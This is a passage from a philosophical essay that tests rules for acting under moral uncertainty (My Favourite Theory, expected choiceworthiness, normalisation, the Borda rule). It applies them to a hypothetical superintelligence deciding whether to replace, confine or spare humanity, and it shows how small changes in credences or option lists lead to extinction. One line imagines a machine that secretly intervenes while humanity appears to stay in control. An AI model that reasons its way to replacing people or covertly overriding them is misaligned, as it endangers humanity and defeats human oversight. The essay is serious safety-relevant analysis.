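An obvious remedy is to compare options instead of theories. Under My Favourite Option, an option is appropriate if and only if no other option is more likely to be permissible. Tracy would choose the equal distribution whether she counted prioritarianism as one theory or as 98.

In the shared case, suppose the rights view permits both LEAVE and RESERVE, since neither violates anyone's rights, and each of the other theories permits only its top option. The probability that an option is permissible is then the sum of the credences in the theories that permit it. The last column gives the probabilities if END is unavailable.

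| Option | Theories that permit it | Probability of being permissible | Without END |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| REPLACE | Total view | 44% | 54% |
| RESERVE | Rights view | 26% | 26% |
| LEAVE | Rights view, human-centred view | 46% | 46% |
| END | Suffering-focused view | 10% | – |

LEAVE wins by two percentage points, so humanity keeps everything. If one percentage point of credence moved from the human-centred view to the total view, LEAVE and REPLACE would tie at 45 per cent. Any further shift in that direction would make REPLACE win, and humanity would go extinct.

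Removing END, the option of ending all sentient life, does more damage, because humanity then no longer survives under this rule. The machine would not have chosen END, which has only a 10 per cent chance of being permissible. But without it, REPLACE becomes the best option on the suffering-focused view, gains those 10 points, and wins by 54 per cent to 46.

Adding an option can be just as dangerous. Suppose the machine could leave humanity in control but secretly intervene to prevent wars. The human-centred view might rank this above LEAVE because humanity's projects would last longer, while the rights view might forbid the deception. LEAVE would drop to 26 per cent, the new option would get 20, and REPLACE would win with 44. Splitting REPLACE into several options would instead help humanity. One version of the total view might favour a universe full of pleasure, another a universe full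 of satisfied desires, and a third a universe of knowledge and friendship. If the machine treated these as three separate ways of replacing humanity, none would have more than 15 per cent. My Favourite Option therefore depends on how options are divided, even though it avoids the problem of how to count theories.

MacAskill and Ord raise another difficulty, known as a value pump, which is a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave the agent worse off. Ursula has 33, 33 and 34 per cent credence in three theories, which rank four options, from best to worst, as follows:

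- Theory 1: A, A-minus, C, B
- Theory 2: C, B, A, A-minus
- Theory 3: B, A, A-minus, C

Ursula starts with A. Theories 2 and 3 prefer B, so she swaps A for B when offered it. She then swaps B for C, which Theories 1 and 2 prefer, and C for A-minus, which Theories 1 and 3 prefer. All three theories rank A-minus below A, the option she started with. Ursula could protect herself in this case by foreseeing the trades and stopping early, but MacAskill and Ord cite work by Wlodek Rabinowicz showing that foresight doesn't help in some more complex cases. A machine that had chosen REPLACE would have no more trades to make, at least over humanity, but one that had chosen RESERVE might accept a series of trades that left humanity with a smaller reserve.

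Gustafsson uses value pumps to defend My Favourite Theory against Tracy's case. He argues that critics who object that Tracy is almost certain to act wrongly are relying on My Favourite Option or a weaker form of it, which leads to the same cycles. Critics who instead think the 98 prioritarianisms should be grouped together must, he argues, believe there is a right way to count theories, and My Favourite Theory can adopt it. He adds that a theory with an arbitrary element, such as the exact weight prioritarians give to the worse off, may deserve a disadvantage because arbitrariness counts against a theory.

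MacAskill and colleagues, answering an earlier version of this argument, deny that they rely on a general ban on doing what is almost certainly wrong. They also accept that their own account can produce cycles of choices. Gustafsson's point about arbitrariness is weak. If an arbitrary element makes the total view less credible, the machine should already have allowed for that when it gave the view 44 per cent, and splitting the view into versions would count the arbitrariness against it twice. He is right that critics who want to group the prioritarianisms need a principle for doing so. But a machine that follows My Favourite Theory needs one too, and humanity's survival may depend on which principle it uses.

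Christian Tarsney has suggested a rule that Gustafsson calls Coarse-Grained My Favourite Theory. The agent groups theories that are similar enough in content to share a unit of value, then does what the most credible group recommends in aggregate. The versions of the total view would form one group, with 44 per cent credence, and the machine would go back to choosing REPLACE. The suffering-focused view might join this group, since it is concerned with some of the same experiences, and raise the group's credence to 54 per cent. Humanity would still die, because both views rank REPLACE above RESERVE and LEAVE. MacAskill and colleagues object that the rule doesn't help Tracy if her 98 versions of prioritarianism have no common unit.

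### Trivial gains and atrocities

Both rules ignore how much is at stake. MacAskill and Ord imagine someone who can seriously harm many people to prevent a slightly greater harm to another group. She has 51 per cent credence that there is no moral difference between causing harm and allowing it, in which case holding back would be slightly wrong. She has 49 per cent credence that there is a difference, in which case going ahead would be gravely wrong. Under both My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option she should go ahead, which MacAskill and Ord call morally reckless.

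The rules can also exclude compromises. In another of MacAskill and Ord's cases, Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. The whole vial would bring Anne to a welfare level of 50 or Charlotte to 100, and splitting it would bring each to 49. Whichever patient gets none will die. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on either view (49 against 50, or 98 against 100), so both rules exclude it and let her give the whole vial to either patient. MacAskill and Ord think she should split it.

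RESERVE is in a similar position. It falls one point short of the best option on the total view and ten points short on the rights view, but only the rights view counts it as permissible, so only that view counts in its favour under My Favourite Option. If the total view permitted any option within 1 per cent of the best, RESERVE would win with a 70 per cent probability of being permissible. Humanity's survival could therefore depend on a theory's threshold for permissibility, even if its scores stayed the same.

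Gustafsson replies that the objection about stakes assumes that amounts of value can be compared across theories, which defenders of My Favourite Theory deny. Moral theories typically include no rule for converting their units into those of other theories, so a person can have some credence in two theories without being committed to an exchange rate between them. His example is total and average utilitarianism. If everyone in a population of eight billion gained one unit of wellbeing, the total would rise by eight billion units and the average by one. Treating a unit of average wellbeing as equal to a unit of total wellbeing would leave average utilitarianism with almost no influence on most choices, and any other rate seems arbitrary.

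This reply is stronger than it first looks, because each theory applies "slightly wrong" and "gravely wrong" by its own standards, not on a common scale. In the shared case, choosing RESERVE loses only one point on the total view, but that point could represent more wellbeing than there has ever been on Earth.

Still, a theory can classify an act as an atrocity by its own standards, without comparison with other theories, and both rules give that verdict no more weight than a verdict that an act is slightly wrong. MacAskill and colleagues argue that agents should take such differences in severity into account even when the theories have no common unit. Gustafsson has since abandoned My Favourite Theory because of what it prescribes over a sequence of choices, but he still thinks any exchange rate between theories is arbitrary.

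## Maximising expected choiceworthiness and the pull of astronomical stakes

An agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness takes severity into account by averaging. For each option A, it multiplies the option's score on each theory by its credence in that theory, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total:

EC(A) = p<sub>1</sub> × CW<sub>1</sub>(A) + p<sub>2</sub> × CW<sub>2</sub>(A) + … + p<sub>n</sub> × CW<sub>n</sub>(A)

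Here p<sub>1</sub> is the agent's credence in the first theory and CW<sub>1</sub>(A) is the choiceworthiness of A on that theory. Ted Lockhart defended a version of the rule in 2000 and Andrew Sepielli another in 2009. MacAskill and colleagues have since developed it most systematically.

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, gives the example of someone who can avoid a trivial social awkwardness by lying. She has two-thirds credence in utilitarianism, on which the lie scores 2 and the truth 1, and one-third credence in Kant's ethics, on which the lie scores −100 and the truth 10. Weighted by her credences, the lie averages −32 and the truth 4, so she should tell the truth even though she thinks lying is probably right.

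In the shared case, each theory adds the following amounts to each option's total if a point is worth the same on every theory.

| Option | Total view | Rights view | Human-centred view | Suffering-focused view | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| REPLACE | 44.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 52.0 |
| RESERVE | 43.6 | 23.4 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 82.0 |
| LEAVE | 8.8 | 26.0 | 20.0 | 0 | 54.8 |
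| END | 0 | 2.6 | 0 | 10.0 | 12.6 |

RESERVE wins by 27 points, although no theory ranks it first. This verdict is much less fragile than those of My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option. If the credences in the other three theories stay in the same proportions, RESERVE wins whenever the machine's credence in the total view is between about 15 and 98 per cent. Splitting the total view into three versions that give the options the same scores doesn't change the result, because the sum adds their credences back together. Neither does removing END, provided the remaining scores stay the same.

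### The parallel with ordinary risk

The rule copies expected utility theory, the standard account of how to choose when unsure about facts. Jill, the doctor with three drugs, used expected utility theory when she multiplied the value of a cure or a death by its probability. MacAskill and Ord point out that nobody switches to another theory when the uncertain fact concerns biology instead of physics, and they think it would be arbitrary to switch when the uncertainty concerns morality.

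LSE's *What ought to be our response to moral uncertainty* (2023) questions this argument. Risk analysts often distinguish between kinds of uncertainty, for example between randomness in the world and gaps in their own knowledge. Treating moral uncertainty differently would be arbitrary only if no comparable kind of uncertainty called for different treatment.

Moral truths, if there are any, hold necessarily, so utilitarianism doesn't seem to have a 44 per cent chance of being true in the way that a coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. MacAskill and Ord reply that people can still have credences about necessary truths and act on them. Their example is a bet that pays $10 if the thousandth digit of π is a 7. No chance is involved, but someone who hasn't worked out the digit should have a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7, and should pay up to $1 for the bet.

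Their best argument concerns Sophie, who is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that she shouldn't eat a person, but she doesn't know whether chickens are persons. She also doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens experience (a factual question) or about what makes something a person (a moral one). If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, it could be worth a lot of effort to find out which kind she had, which seems bizarre.

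LSE's objection doesn't defeat the chicken case, because the case doesn't depend on the premise that people should treat all uncertainty alike. A superintelligence would often be in Sophie's position. For example, if it doubted whether a digital mind could have a good life, it might not be able to tell how much of its doubt was about what goes on inside the mind and how much was about what makes a life good.

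### Putting the theories on one scale

RESERVE's total of 82 depends on treating 100 points on the total view as worth the same as 100 points on the rights view. MacAskill and Ord accept that their rule applies only where such comparisons are possible, but they think some are easy. For example, utilitarianism and a variant that ignores only Richard Nixon's wellbeing clearly give everybody else's wellbeing the same weight.

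MacAskill and colleagues show that converting between less similar theories in the same way, by finding something they agree on, can go wrong. In their example, Annie and Betty are both 16, and a drug would give each of them nine more years. Utilitarianism and prioritarianism agree that saving both is twice as good as saving one, so one might use the value of saving one as a common unit. Utilitarianism values Annie's nine years at 9. A prioritarian theory that values a life at the square root of its length values them at 1, because the square root of 25 is one more than the square root of 16. One prioritarian unit is therefore worth nine utilitarian ones. But if both women are 64, the prioritarian theory values the same nine years at only about half a unit, so the exchange rate roughly doubles.

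The total view and the rights view have even less in common, so it makes sense to leave the exchange rate open and see how much depends on it. Suppose the machine multiplies all the total view's scores by a number s and leaves the other theories as they are. The two leading options then have these totals:

- REPLACE: 44s + 8
- RESERVE: 43.56s + 38.4

REPLACE overtakes RESERVE when 0.44s exceeds 30.4, or when s is above about 69. The 0.44 is the one point by which RESERVE trails REPLACE on the total view, multiplied by that view's credence of 44 per cent. The 30.4 is the combined margin for RESERVE over REPLACE on the other theories: 23.4 from the rights view plus 10 from the human-centred view, minus 3 from the suffering-focused view, which ranks REPLACE higher. If s falls below about 0.22, LEAVE ranks first.

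RESERVE therefore wins over a wide range of scales, and a smaller reserve would widen the range. If the reserve reduces the possible gain on the total view by a fraction c, REPLACE wins when s exceeds about 0.69/c. A reserve of 0.01 per cent raises this threshold to about 6,900. Bostrom's reserve of one galaxy in a hundred billion raises it to about 69 billion.

Multiplying both sides of the condition by c shows that REPLACE wins when c × s exceeds 0.69. This product measures the absolute size of the loss, compared with what is at stake on the other theories. So although the condition seems to support Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence could spare humanity while giving up almost nothing, making the reserve a thousand times smaller doesn't protect people if the universe turns out to hold a million times more value.

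### Why a tiny reserve can still cost too much

To judge whether the loss could be that large, the machine needs an exchange rate between killings and happy lives. MacAskill and Ord suggest one for moderate deontology. If a theory permits killing one person to save ten thousand lives, it seems natural to treat the wrong of the killing as equal in size to the good of saving ten thousand.

If the rights view's full range of 100 points represents the killing of eight billion people, it is worth 8 × 10<sup>13</sup> saved lives at this rate. On the total view, creating a happy life is worth as much as saving one with the same wellbeing. If the human-centred and suffering-focused views also keep their present size relative to the rights view, the machine will spare humanity only if the reserve prevents fewer than about 5.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> happy lives from being created, which is 69 per cent of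 8 × 10<sup>13</sup>.

Published figures for the number of lives at stake vary by many orders of magnitude. D'Alessandro uses 10<sup>23</sup> for a civilisation that colonises galaxies and 10<sup>38</sup> for one that mass-produces digital minds. Häggström's 10<sup>45</sup> covers only hedonium in the Milky Way. If a hundred billion other galaxies could each hold as many minds, the total would be about 10<sup>56</sup>. The figures of 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>56</sup> assume that a civilisation can reach other galaxies, and every figure except 10<sup>23</sup> assumes that digital minds have wellbeing. The table treats each figure as the total number of happy lives that REPLACE would create.

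| Happy lives at stake | Lost to a 0.01% reserve | Lost to a reserve of one part in a hundred billion |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10<sup>23</sup> | 10<sup>19</sup> | 10<sup>12</sup> |
| 10<sup>38</sup> | 10<sup>34</sup> | 10<sup>27</sup> |
| 10<sup>56</sup> | 10<sup>52</sup> | 10<sup>45</sup> |

Only one of the six losses is below the limit of 5.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>, so the machine kills everyone in the other five cases. On the highest estimate, confining humanity to a single star in the Milky Way wouldn't help, because that star's resources could still support 10<sup>34</sup> happy minds if the galaxy has about a hundred billion stars.

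These results depend on an illustrative rate of ten thousand lives per killing. A stricter rights view would set the rate higher, but to protect a one-galaxy reserve when 10<sup>38</sup> lives are at stake, it would have to set it at about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> happy lives per killing. The reserve is no safer if the rights view gives no weight to creating happy people, as many deontologists think it should, because the total view still counts those lives and its score is still part of the sum.

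Lowering the machine's credence in the total view doesn't help much either. MacAskill and Ord use credences to answer a different objection, that their rule could require people in rich countries to give away much of their income. They reply that excessive demands are a reason to have less credence in a moral theory, and that holding them against the decision rule as well would count them twice. A defender could say the same about human extinction, that anyone who finds REPLACE monstrous should already have reduced their credence in the total view. But with 10<sup>38</sup> lives at stake and a one-galaxy reserve, the machine would choose REPLACE unless its credence in the total view was below about one in 23 trillion.

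This is an example of swamping, in which a theory with very high stakes determines the choice even though the agent thinks it is almost certainly false.

### Swamping in humanity's favour

Giving the rights view high stakes would protect people instead. If the machine multiplies that view's scores by more than about 11.4 and leaves the other scores unchanged, LEAVE wins, and humanity keeps every reachable resource. REPLACE can't win however large the multiplier becomes, because it scores 0 on the rights view. People's safety would then depend on someone having chosen a large multiplier for the rights view and not for another theory.

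MacAskill and colleagues think many moral theories share a single scale of choiceworthiness that is independent of each theory. Two theories could then match on every choice and every explanation, even though everything matters ten thousand times as much under one as under the other. They call the higher-stakes theory an amplification of the other. Baker argues that an agent can't rule out amplifications, because the usual grounds for preferring one theory to another, such as simplicity or the plausibility of its verdicts, don't distinguish an amplification from the original.

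In the shared case, even a small credence in an amplified theory could be fatal. Suppose the machine divides its 44 per cent credence in the total view, giving 99 per cent of it to the ordinary version and 1 per cent to a version with stakes ten thousand times as high. The total view's scores then average about 101 times their original size, which is above the threshold of 69, so the machine chooses REPLACE. If it treats the rights view the same way, RESERVE wins again. People's lives would then depend on whether the machine had considered the same amplifications of both theories.

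Infinite stakes make the problem worse. In an example from MacAskill and Ord, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He has 99 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in an absolutist theory on which lying is wrong whatever the consequences. If absolutism makes lying infinitely bad, lying has an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity, and Doug must let ten people die. A machine with any credence in an absolute ban on killing would reject REPLACE and END for the same reason.

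That guarantee for humanity fails if the machine also has some credence in a theory on which it is infinitely wrong not to create as many happy minds as possible. REPLACE is then infinitely bad on one theory and infinitely good on another. Adding minus infinity to plus infinity gives no defined result, so the rule can no longer recommend anything. MacAskill and colleagues admit that, without a solution, this "simply breaks" their rule.

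Baker considers a type of arithmetic in which an agent can add and subtract infinite amounts. This would let the machine compare the options again, but small credences could then decide whether people live. Suppose the machine has a credence of 0.5 per cent that killing everyone is infinitely wrong and 0.4 per cent that failing to replace them is equally wrong. It spares humanity because 0.5 is greater than 0.4, and the other 99.1 per cent of its credence has no influence on the decision. Moving 0.2 percentage points from the first theory to the second would reverse it.

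MacAskill and colleagues reply that infinite values cause the same trouble when we are uncertain about facts. For example, everyone should give some chance to the possibility that going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven. They expect the same solution to work for both kinds of uncertainty. Baker doubts this. One proposed solution is to limit how good or bad anything can be, but the total view has no such limit, since another happy life always makes the world better by the same amount. A machine that imposed a limit would replace the total view with a different theory.

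They also suggest that Doug could assume that the two theories agree about how bad lying is, rather than about the value of a life. The absolutist's concern for saving lives then becomes infinitesimal, and Doug can lie. In the version of the example they work through, he can do so even if he gives this comparison only about a hundredth as much credence as absolutism. But the same move would remove humanity's protection. If the theories agree about how bad it is to kill a person, the value of enough happy minds on the total view can again outweigh eight billion killings.

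The problem may extend beyond particular infinite theories. Côté (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, argues that expected choiceworthiness is undefined under reasonable and very minimal definitions of a moral theory, and claims that any theory of decision-making under moral uncertainty must produce pathological results. If he is right, the machine couldn't avoid such results just by adopting a different rule. The shared case has definite totals because it stipulates four theories and gives each option a finite score. A real superintelligence would have to decide which theories to include.

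### Giving every theory an equal say

One way to prevent swamping is normalisation, which rescales the theories so that none can gain influence by having higher stakes. Lockhart proposed range normalisation, which makes each theory's best option in a given choice equally good and its worst equally bad. The shared case uses this method to score options from 0 to 100. If someone multiplies the total view's scores by a million, the machine rescales them to 0–100 and still chooses RESERVE.

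Lockhart compared this to counting every voter's ballot equally, however strongly the voter feels. Sepielli objected that using the best and worst options as fixed points is arbitrary, and that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. MacAskill and colleagues partly agree. If one theory really has more at stake, they think an agent should represent it that way. But if there is no fact about how two theories compare, they think equally credible theories should have equal influence on the decision.

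They argue that range normalisation fails to provide this. In one of their examples, Sophie could save her family from a murderer at the door by lying. She is 99 per cent certain of a version of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is forcing ten billion people to live in agony, and has 1 per cent credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. If she sets the theories' ranges equal across all possible choices, one lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. She would have to tell the truth even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001 per cent.

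Their alternative is to equalise variance, which measures how widely a theory's scores are spread around their average. The agent subtracts the theory's average score from each option's score and divides by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. They offer two arguments that this gives theories an equal say. First, a theory that scores every option the same has no influence on a choice, and the standard deviation measures how far a theory is from that indifference. Second, if the agent starts with no idea how its credence will be divided, variance normalisation is the only method under which the same tiny increase in credence benefits each theory equally by that theory's own standards.

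In the shared case, variance normalisation gives RESERVE 0.70, LEAVE 0.11, REPLACE 0.02 and END −0.83, if the four options have equal weight. Both methods therefore rank RESERVE first, by similarly wide margins.

Under both methods, however, whether humanity survives can depend on an option that nobody would choose. Suppose the machine could also choose TORMENT, which keeps everyone alive in endless agony on a small share of resources and uses the rest for other minds. TORMENT might score 98 on the total view's original scale, because the victims would be few compared with the happy minds. It might score 20 on the suffering-focused view, below RESERVE but above letting people spread suffering across the universe. On the rights and human-centred views, it would be far worse than killing everyone and might score −1,900 on each.

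Range normalisation then squeezes all the other options into the top 5 per cent of the scale on the rights and human-centred views. On the rights view, for example, the difference between REPLACE and RESERVE shrinks from 90 points to 4.5. The scores on the total and suffering-focused views don't change, and REPLACE scores higher than RESERVE on both, so it wins by 93.8 to 92.0. Variance normalisation also favours REPLACE, by 0.62 to 0.57. Under either method, having the option to torture everyone leads the machine to choose REPLACE, which kills everyone.

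Adding an option that is appalling only on the total view could have the opposite effect. If range normalisation then shrank the total view's scores to a fifth of their original size, LEAVE would win.

MacAskill and colleagues know that their method is sensitive to the list of options. To deal with duplicates, they give each option a measure, a weight for how much of the range of possibilities it takes up. If the machine finds two equally good ways of carrying out REPLACE, it divides the weight between them and the result stays the same. TORMENT isn't a duplicate, so the machine must decide how much weight to give it. Under variance normalisation, the machine chooses RESERVE again if TORMENT gets 1 per cent and the other four options share the rest equally, but it chooses REPLACE if all five get equal weight.

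The machine could avoid the problem by normalising over every conceivable option, because TORMENT would then count whether or not it was available. But MacAskill and colleagues think an agent could rarely work out the result. Range normalisation would also fail for the total view, which has no best or worst conceivable option. They tentatively prefer to normalise over only the available options, and they accept that removing an option nobody would choose can then change which remaining option is best.

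Normalisation has another drawback. Baker imagines someone who has equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of what people owe to the world's poor and in Dudeism, a religion that tells its followers to take it easy. It seems obvious that she should spend more of her time and money on helping people than on bowling, because the choice matters far more on Singer's view. But normalisation gives the two views equal influence. A superintelligence that normalises theories would likewise have to give as much influence to a theory on which a universe without people was slightly better as to an equally credible one on which killing them was an atrocity.

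In *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, Leicht (2023) tries to give theories equal influence while leaving some room for differences in stakes. Each theory gets the same number of points, which can be spread evenly across the options or concentrated on a few. With 100 points per theory, RESERVE gets 40.2 in the shared case, ahead of LEAVE on 28.8 and REPLACE on 24.4. But the method allows no negative scores, so adding TORMENT requires raising every score on the rights and human-centred views by 1,900. The points for those theories are then split almost evenly among the other four options, and REPLACE beats RESERVE by 28.0 to 26.8.

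## Letting the theories vote: the Borda rule and its rivals

An agent doesn't need a common scale for moral theories if it uses only the order in which each theory ranks the options. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, developed this approach by comparing moral uncertainty with social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Each theory's ranking serves as a ballot, weighted by the agent's credence in that theory. MacAskill and colleagues compare this weighting to the European Council, where a country's votes depend on its population.

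Voting works for theories that only rank options, as Kant's ethics may do, whereas maximising expected choiceworthiness requires numbers to average. Voting also prevents swamping, because the total view's ballot has a weight of 44 per cent however much is at stake on that view. If the universe turned out to hold a million times as many happy minds, REPLACE would still be only one place above RESERVE on that ballot.

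### Three ways to count the ballots

In the shared case, the theories rank the options as follows.

| Theory | Credence | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---:|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 44% | REPLACE | RESERVE | LEAVE | END |
| Rights view | 26% | LEAVE | RESERVE | END | REPLACE |
| Human-centred view | 20% | LEAVE | RESERVE | REPLACE | END |
| Suffering-focused view | 10% | END | REPLACE | RESERVE | LEAVE |

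Plurality voting counts only first choices. LEAVE wins with 46 per cent, ahead of REPLACE with 44, END with 10 and RESERVE with none. My Favourite Option gives the same result if each theory permits only its first choice.

In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet proposed comparing the options two at a time. An option that beats every other option is a Condorcet winner. REPLACE is the Condorcet winner here because it beats RESERVE and LEAVE by 54 per cent to 46 and END by 64 to 36. Under this rule, the machine therefore chooses REPLACE, which means killing everyone.

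The suffering-focused view decides REPLACE's contests with RESERVE and LEAVE, although the machine has only 10 per cent credence in it. In each contest, the total view gives REPLACE 44 per cent, and the rights and human-centred views together give its rival 46. The suffering-focused view ranks END first, but END is not in these contests, so the view's 10 per cent goes to its second choice, REPLACE. If strong safeguards against suffering moved RESERVE above REPLACE on this view, RESERVE would win and humanity would survive. RESERVE would beat REPLACE by 56 to 44, LEAVE by 54 to 46 and END by 90 to 10.

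The Borda rule, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, uses each theory's whole ranking of the options. With four options, a theory's first choice gets 3 points, its second gets 2, its third gets 1 and its last gets 0. For each option, the machine multiplies the points from each theory by its credence in that theory and adds up the results.

| Option | Total view | Rights view | Human-centred view | Suffering-focused view | Borda score |
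|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| REPLACE | 1.32 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.72 |
| RESERVE | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.90 |
| LEAVE | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0 | 1.82 |
| END | 0 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.56 |

RESERVE wins even though no theory ranks it first. Three theories with a combined credence of 90 per cent rank it second, which gives it 1.80 of its 1.90 points.

An option's Borda score is also the sum of its support in all the pairwise contests. REPLACE gets 0.54 + 0.54 + 0.64 = 1.72, and RESERVE gets 0.46 + 0.54 + 0.90 = 1.90. MacAskill and colleagues use a tennis tournament to illustrate how Borda's rule differs from Condorcet's method. The first player beats everybody, but always on a tiebreak in the final set. The second loses to the first by two points and beats everyone else in straight sets. Condorcet's method favours the first player, who wins every match, and Borda's rule favours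 the second, who wins the most points. MacAskill and colleagues don't think it is obvious which is right for moral uncertainty. In the shared case, REPLACE resembles the first player, and RESERVE owes its higher score to its easy victory over END.

### The case for the Borda rule

One argument for the rule starts with Julia, a judge who is very confident that a man accused of murder is innocent. If she acquits him, a crowd outside will riot and several people will die. She can also convict him or order a retrial, which would make a riot much less likely. She has credence in three theories:

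- 35 per cent in a form of utilitarianism, which ranks conviction first, then a retrial, then acquittal.
- 34 per cent in common-sense morality, which ranks a retrial first, then acquittal, then conviction.
- 31 per cent in a deontological theory, which ranks acquittal first, then a retrial, then conviction.

Under plurality voting, Julia should convict, although she has 65 per cent credence in theories that rank conviction last. A retrial ranks first or second on every theory, and MacAskill and colleagues think this should outweigh conviction's one-percentage-point lead in first choices. The Borda rule also favours a retrial, which scores 1.34, compared with 0.96 for acquittal and 0.70 for conviction.

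Pairwise voting also recommends a retrial, but sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. In another of their cases, Jason must hire one of three people. He has 30 per cent credence in a theory that ranks them A, B, C, 30 per cent in one that ranks them B, C, A, and 40 per cent in one that ranks them C, A, B. A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 70 to 30. The Simpson–Kramer method breaks such cycles by choosing the option whose worst defeat is smallest. Under this method, Jason should hire C, whose worst defeat is 60 to 40.

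MacAskill and colleagues reject this method because it can respond perversely to new evidence. They imagine Jane, a military commander with four plans for getting aid through enemy territory. Given her credences in five theories, she should arm her soldiers heavily under the Simpson–Kramer method. New arguments for one theory then lead her to raise her credence in it from one sixteenth to one quarter. That theory ranks heavy arms above bombing an ammunition factory, yet under the same method she should now bomb the factory. Hervé Moulin proved that every method that always picks a Condorcet winner when there is one can fail this way. A superintelligence using such a method could become more confident in the rights view and, for that reason alone, switch to an action that view ranks lower.

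Rules that give points for each place avoid this problem. To single out the Borda rule, MacAskill and colleagues add two requirements. A higher place must always earn more points, and if the agent thinks that, in every pair of options, each is equally likely to be the better one, all the options must tie. H. P. Young proved in 1974 that the Borda rule is the only one of these point-based rules that meets the second requirement.

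That requirement can have troubling results. Suppose the machine has 50 per cent credence in a theory that ranks REPLACE first, RESERVE second and LEAVE last, and 50 per cent in one with the opposite order. Each option gets one point, so the Borda rule permits the machine to kill everyone, even though RESERVE comes last on neither theory. MacAskill and colleagues reply to such objections that preferring the middle option is like being averse to risk. Since their general rule is neutral about risk, they think the voting rule should be too.

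### How END protects people

RESERVE wins in the shared case only because END is on the list. Without END, all four theories rank RESERVE second out of three, so it gets exactly 1 point. REPLACE gets 1.08 and LEAVE gets 0.92, so REPLACE wins and the machine kills everyone. No change in the machine's credences in these theories could make RESERVE the sole winner. The scores of REPLACE and LEAVE always add up to 2, so either both tie with RESERVE or one of them beats it.

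The same thing happens in Jason's case. The Borda rule recommends C, but if A is removed, B beats C by 60 to 40. MacAskill and colleagues accept this, as they do for variance normalisation, though they aren't sure how serious an objection it is. People dislike this feature in elections partly because it encourages voters to lie. In an election with the same rankings as Jason's case, voters who ranked A first could avoid their least favoured result by claiming to rank B first. MacAskill and colleagues point out that theories aren't agents, so they can't misstate their rankings. Tactics might matter more if the machine simulated negotiations between theories before a vote, but in a simple count it already has every ranking.

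Someone still has to list the options, however. A designer who thought END too horrible for a machine to consider might remove it as a precaution, and under the Borda rule, removing it would lead to human extinction.

### Copies that change the winner

Adding an option can also be fatal. Suppose the machine discovers a second way of carrying out REPLACE that causes the victims slightly more pain and gives the new minds slightly worse lives. Every theory ranks it just below the original. There are now five options, so each theory gives four points to its top choice, three to the next, and so on down to zero.

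| Option | Original score | Score with the second version |
|---|---:|---:|
| REPLACE | 1.72 | 2.72 |
| RESERVE | 1.90 | 2.36 |
| LEAVE | 1.82 | 2.28 |
| END | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Second version of REPLACE | – | 1.72 |

REPLACE gains a full point because every theory ranks it above the new version, whereas RESERVE gains only 0.46. Adding the new version therefore makes the machine kill everyone, even though no theory prefers that version to the original.

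Voting theorists call such near-duplicates clones, and under the Borda rule they can help any option. Adding a slightly worse version of LEAVE to the original list would make LEAVE win, 2.82 to RESERVE's 2.44. Adding fourteen versions of END, each slightly worse than the last on every theory, would make END win, 14.56 to 14.50.

Before counting the points, the machine could delete any option that every theory ranks below the same alternative. That would remove all these clones, but a small disagreement between the theories would bring the problem back. If the suffering-focused view ranked the second version of REPLACE above the first, the machine would have to keep both, and the first would still beat RESERVE by 2.62 to 2.36.

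MacAskill and colleagues discuss a case where the duplicates are equally good. A runaway train will kill five people unless Sophie diverts it onto a track where it will kill one person, or pushes a large man into its path. She has 40 per cent credence in utilitarianism, which ranks diverting the train best and doing nothing worst, and 30 per cent in each of two Kantian theories, which both rank doing nothing best. The Borda rule ranks diverting the train first. But if she can divert it by flicking the switch either left or right, and counts these as two options, the rule ranks doing nothing first.

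They solve this by giving each option a measure, as they also do for variance normalisation. An option's score on a theory is the total measure of the options ranked below it minus the total measure of those ranked above it. Flicking the switch left and flicking it right split the measure of diverting the train between them, so Sophie should divert it however many ways there are to do so.

The repair also works for exact duplicates in the shared case. If the machine found six equally good ways of carrying out REPLACE, then REPLACE would win without the repair. The repair makes the six ways share a measure of one quarter, and RESERVE then beats each of them by 0.20 to 0.11.

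It doesn't reliably work for the slightly worse version of REPLACE. Every theory ranks the better version above the worse one, so the better version gains the worse one's whole measure. If the two versions share the quarter equally, the better one beats RESERVE by 0.235 to 0.20. RESERVE wins only if the worse version gets less than 36 per cent of the quarter. A superintelligence could find countless versions of REPLACE that differ slightly in quality, so exact ties might be rare.

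### Who would choose the measure?

The measure also affects the result among the original four options. If END gets less than about 9 per cent of the total and the other three share the rest equally, REPLACE wins. Giving END very little weight would remove most of RESERVE's advantage, even though it might seem prudent to do so for such an outlandish option.

A designer could give every option the same measure, but would first have to decide what counts as one option. If each physical way of carrying out an option counted separately, the result would depend on engineering. A new kind of spacecraft might give the machine many more ways to replace humanity without changing anything of moral importance, yet REPLACE's share of the measure would grow. If the other options divided the rest equally, REPLACE would win once its share passed about 65 per cent.

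Christian Tarsney has raised a general objection of this kind. He doubts that any natural way of defining a measure would avoid making the Borda rule implausibly sensitive to irrelevant facts about the situation. MacAskill and colleagues' argument about exact duplicates doesn't resolve this objection, because it works whatever measure the original options have and so gives the machine no basis for choosing one. The machine can't choose by a Borda vote either, since it would need a measure over the possible measures before it could count the points.

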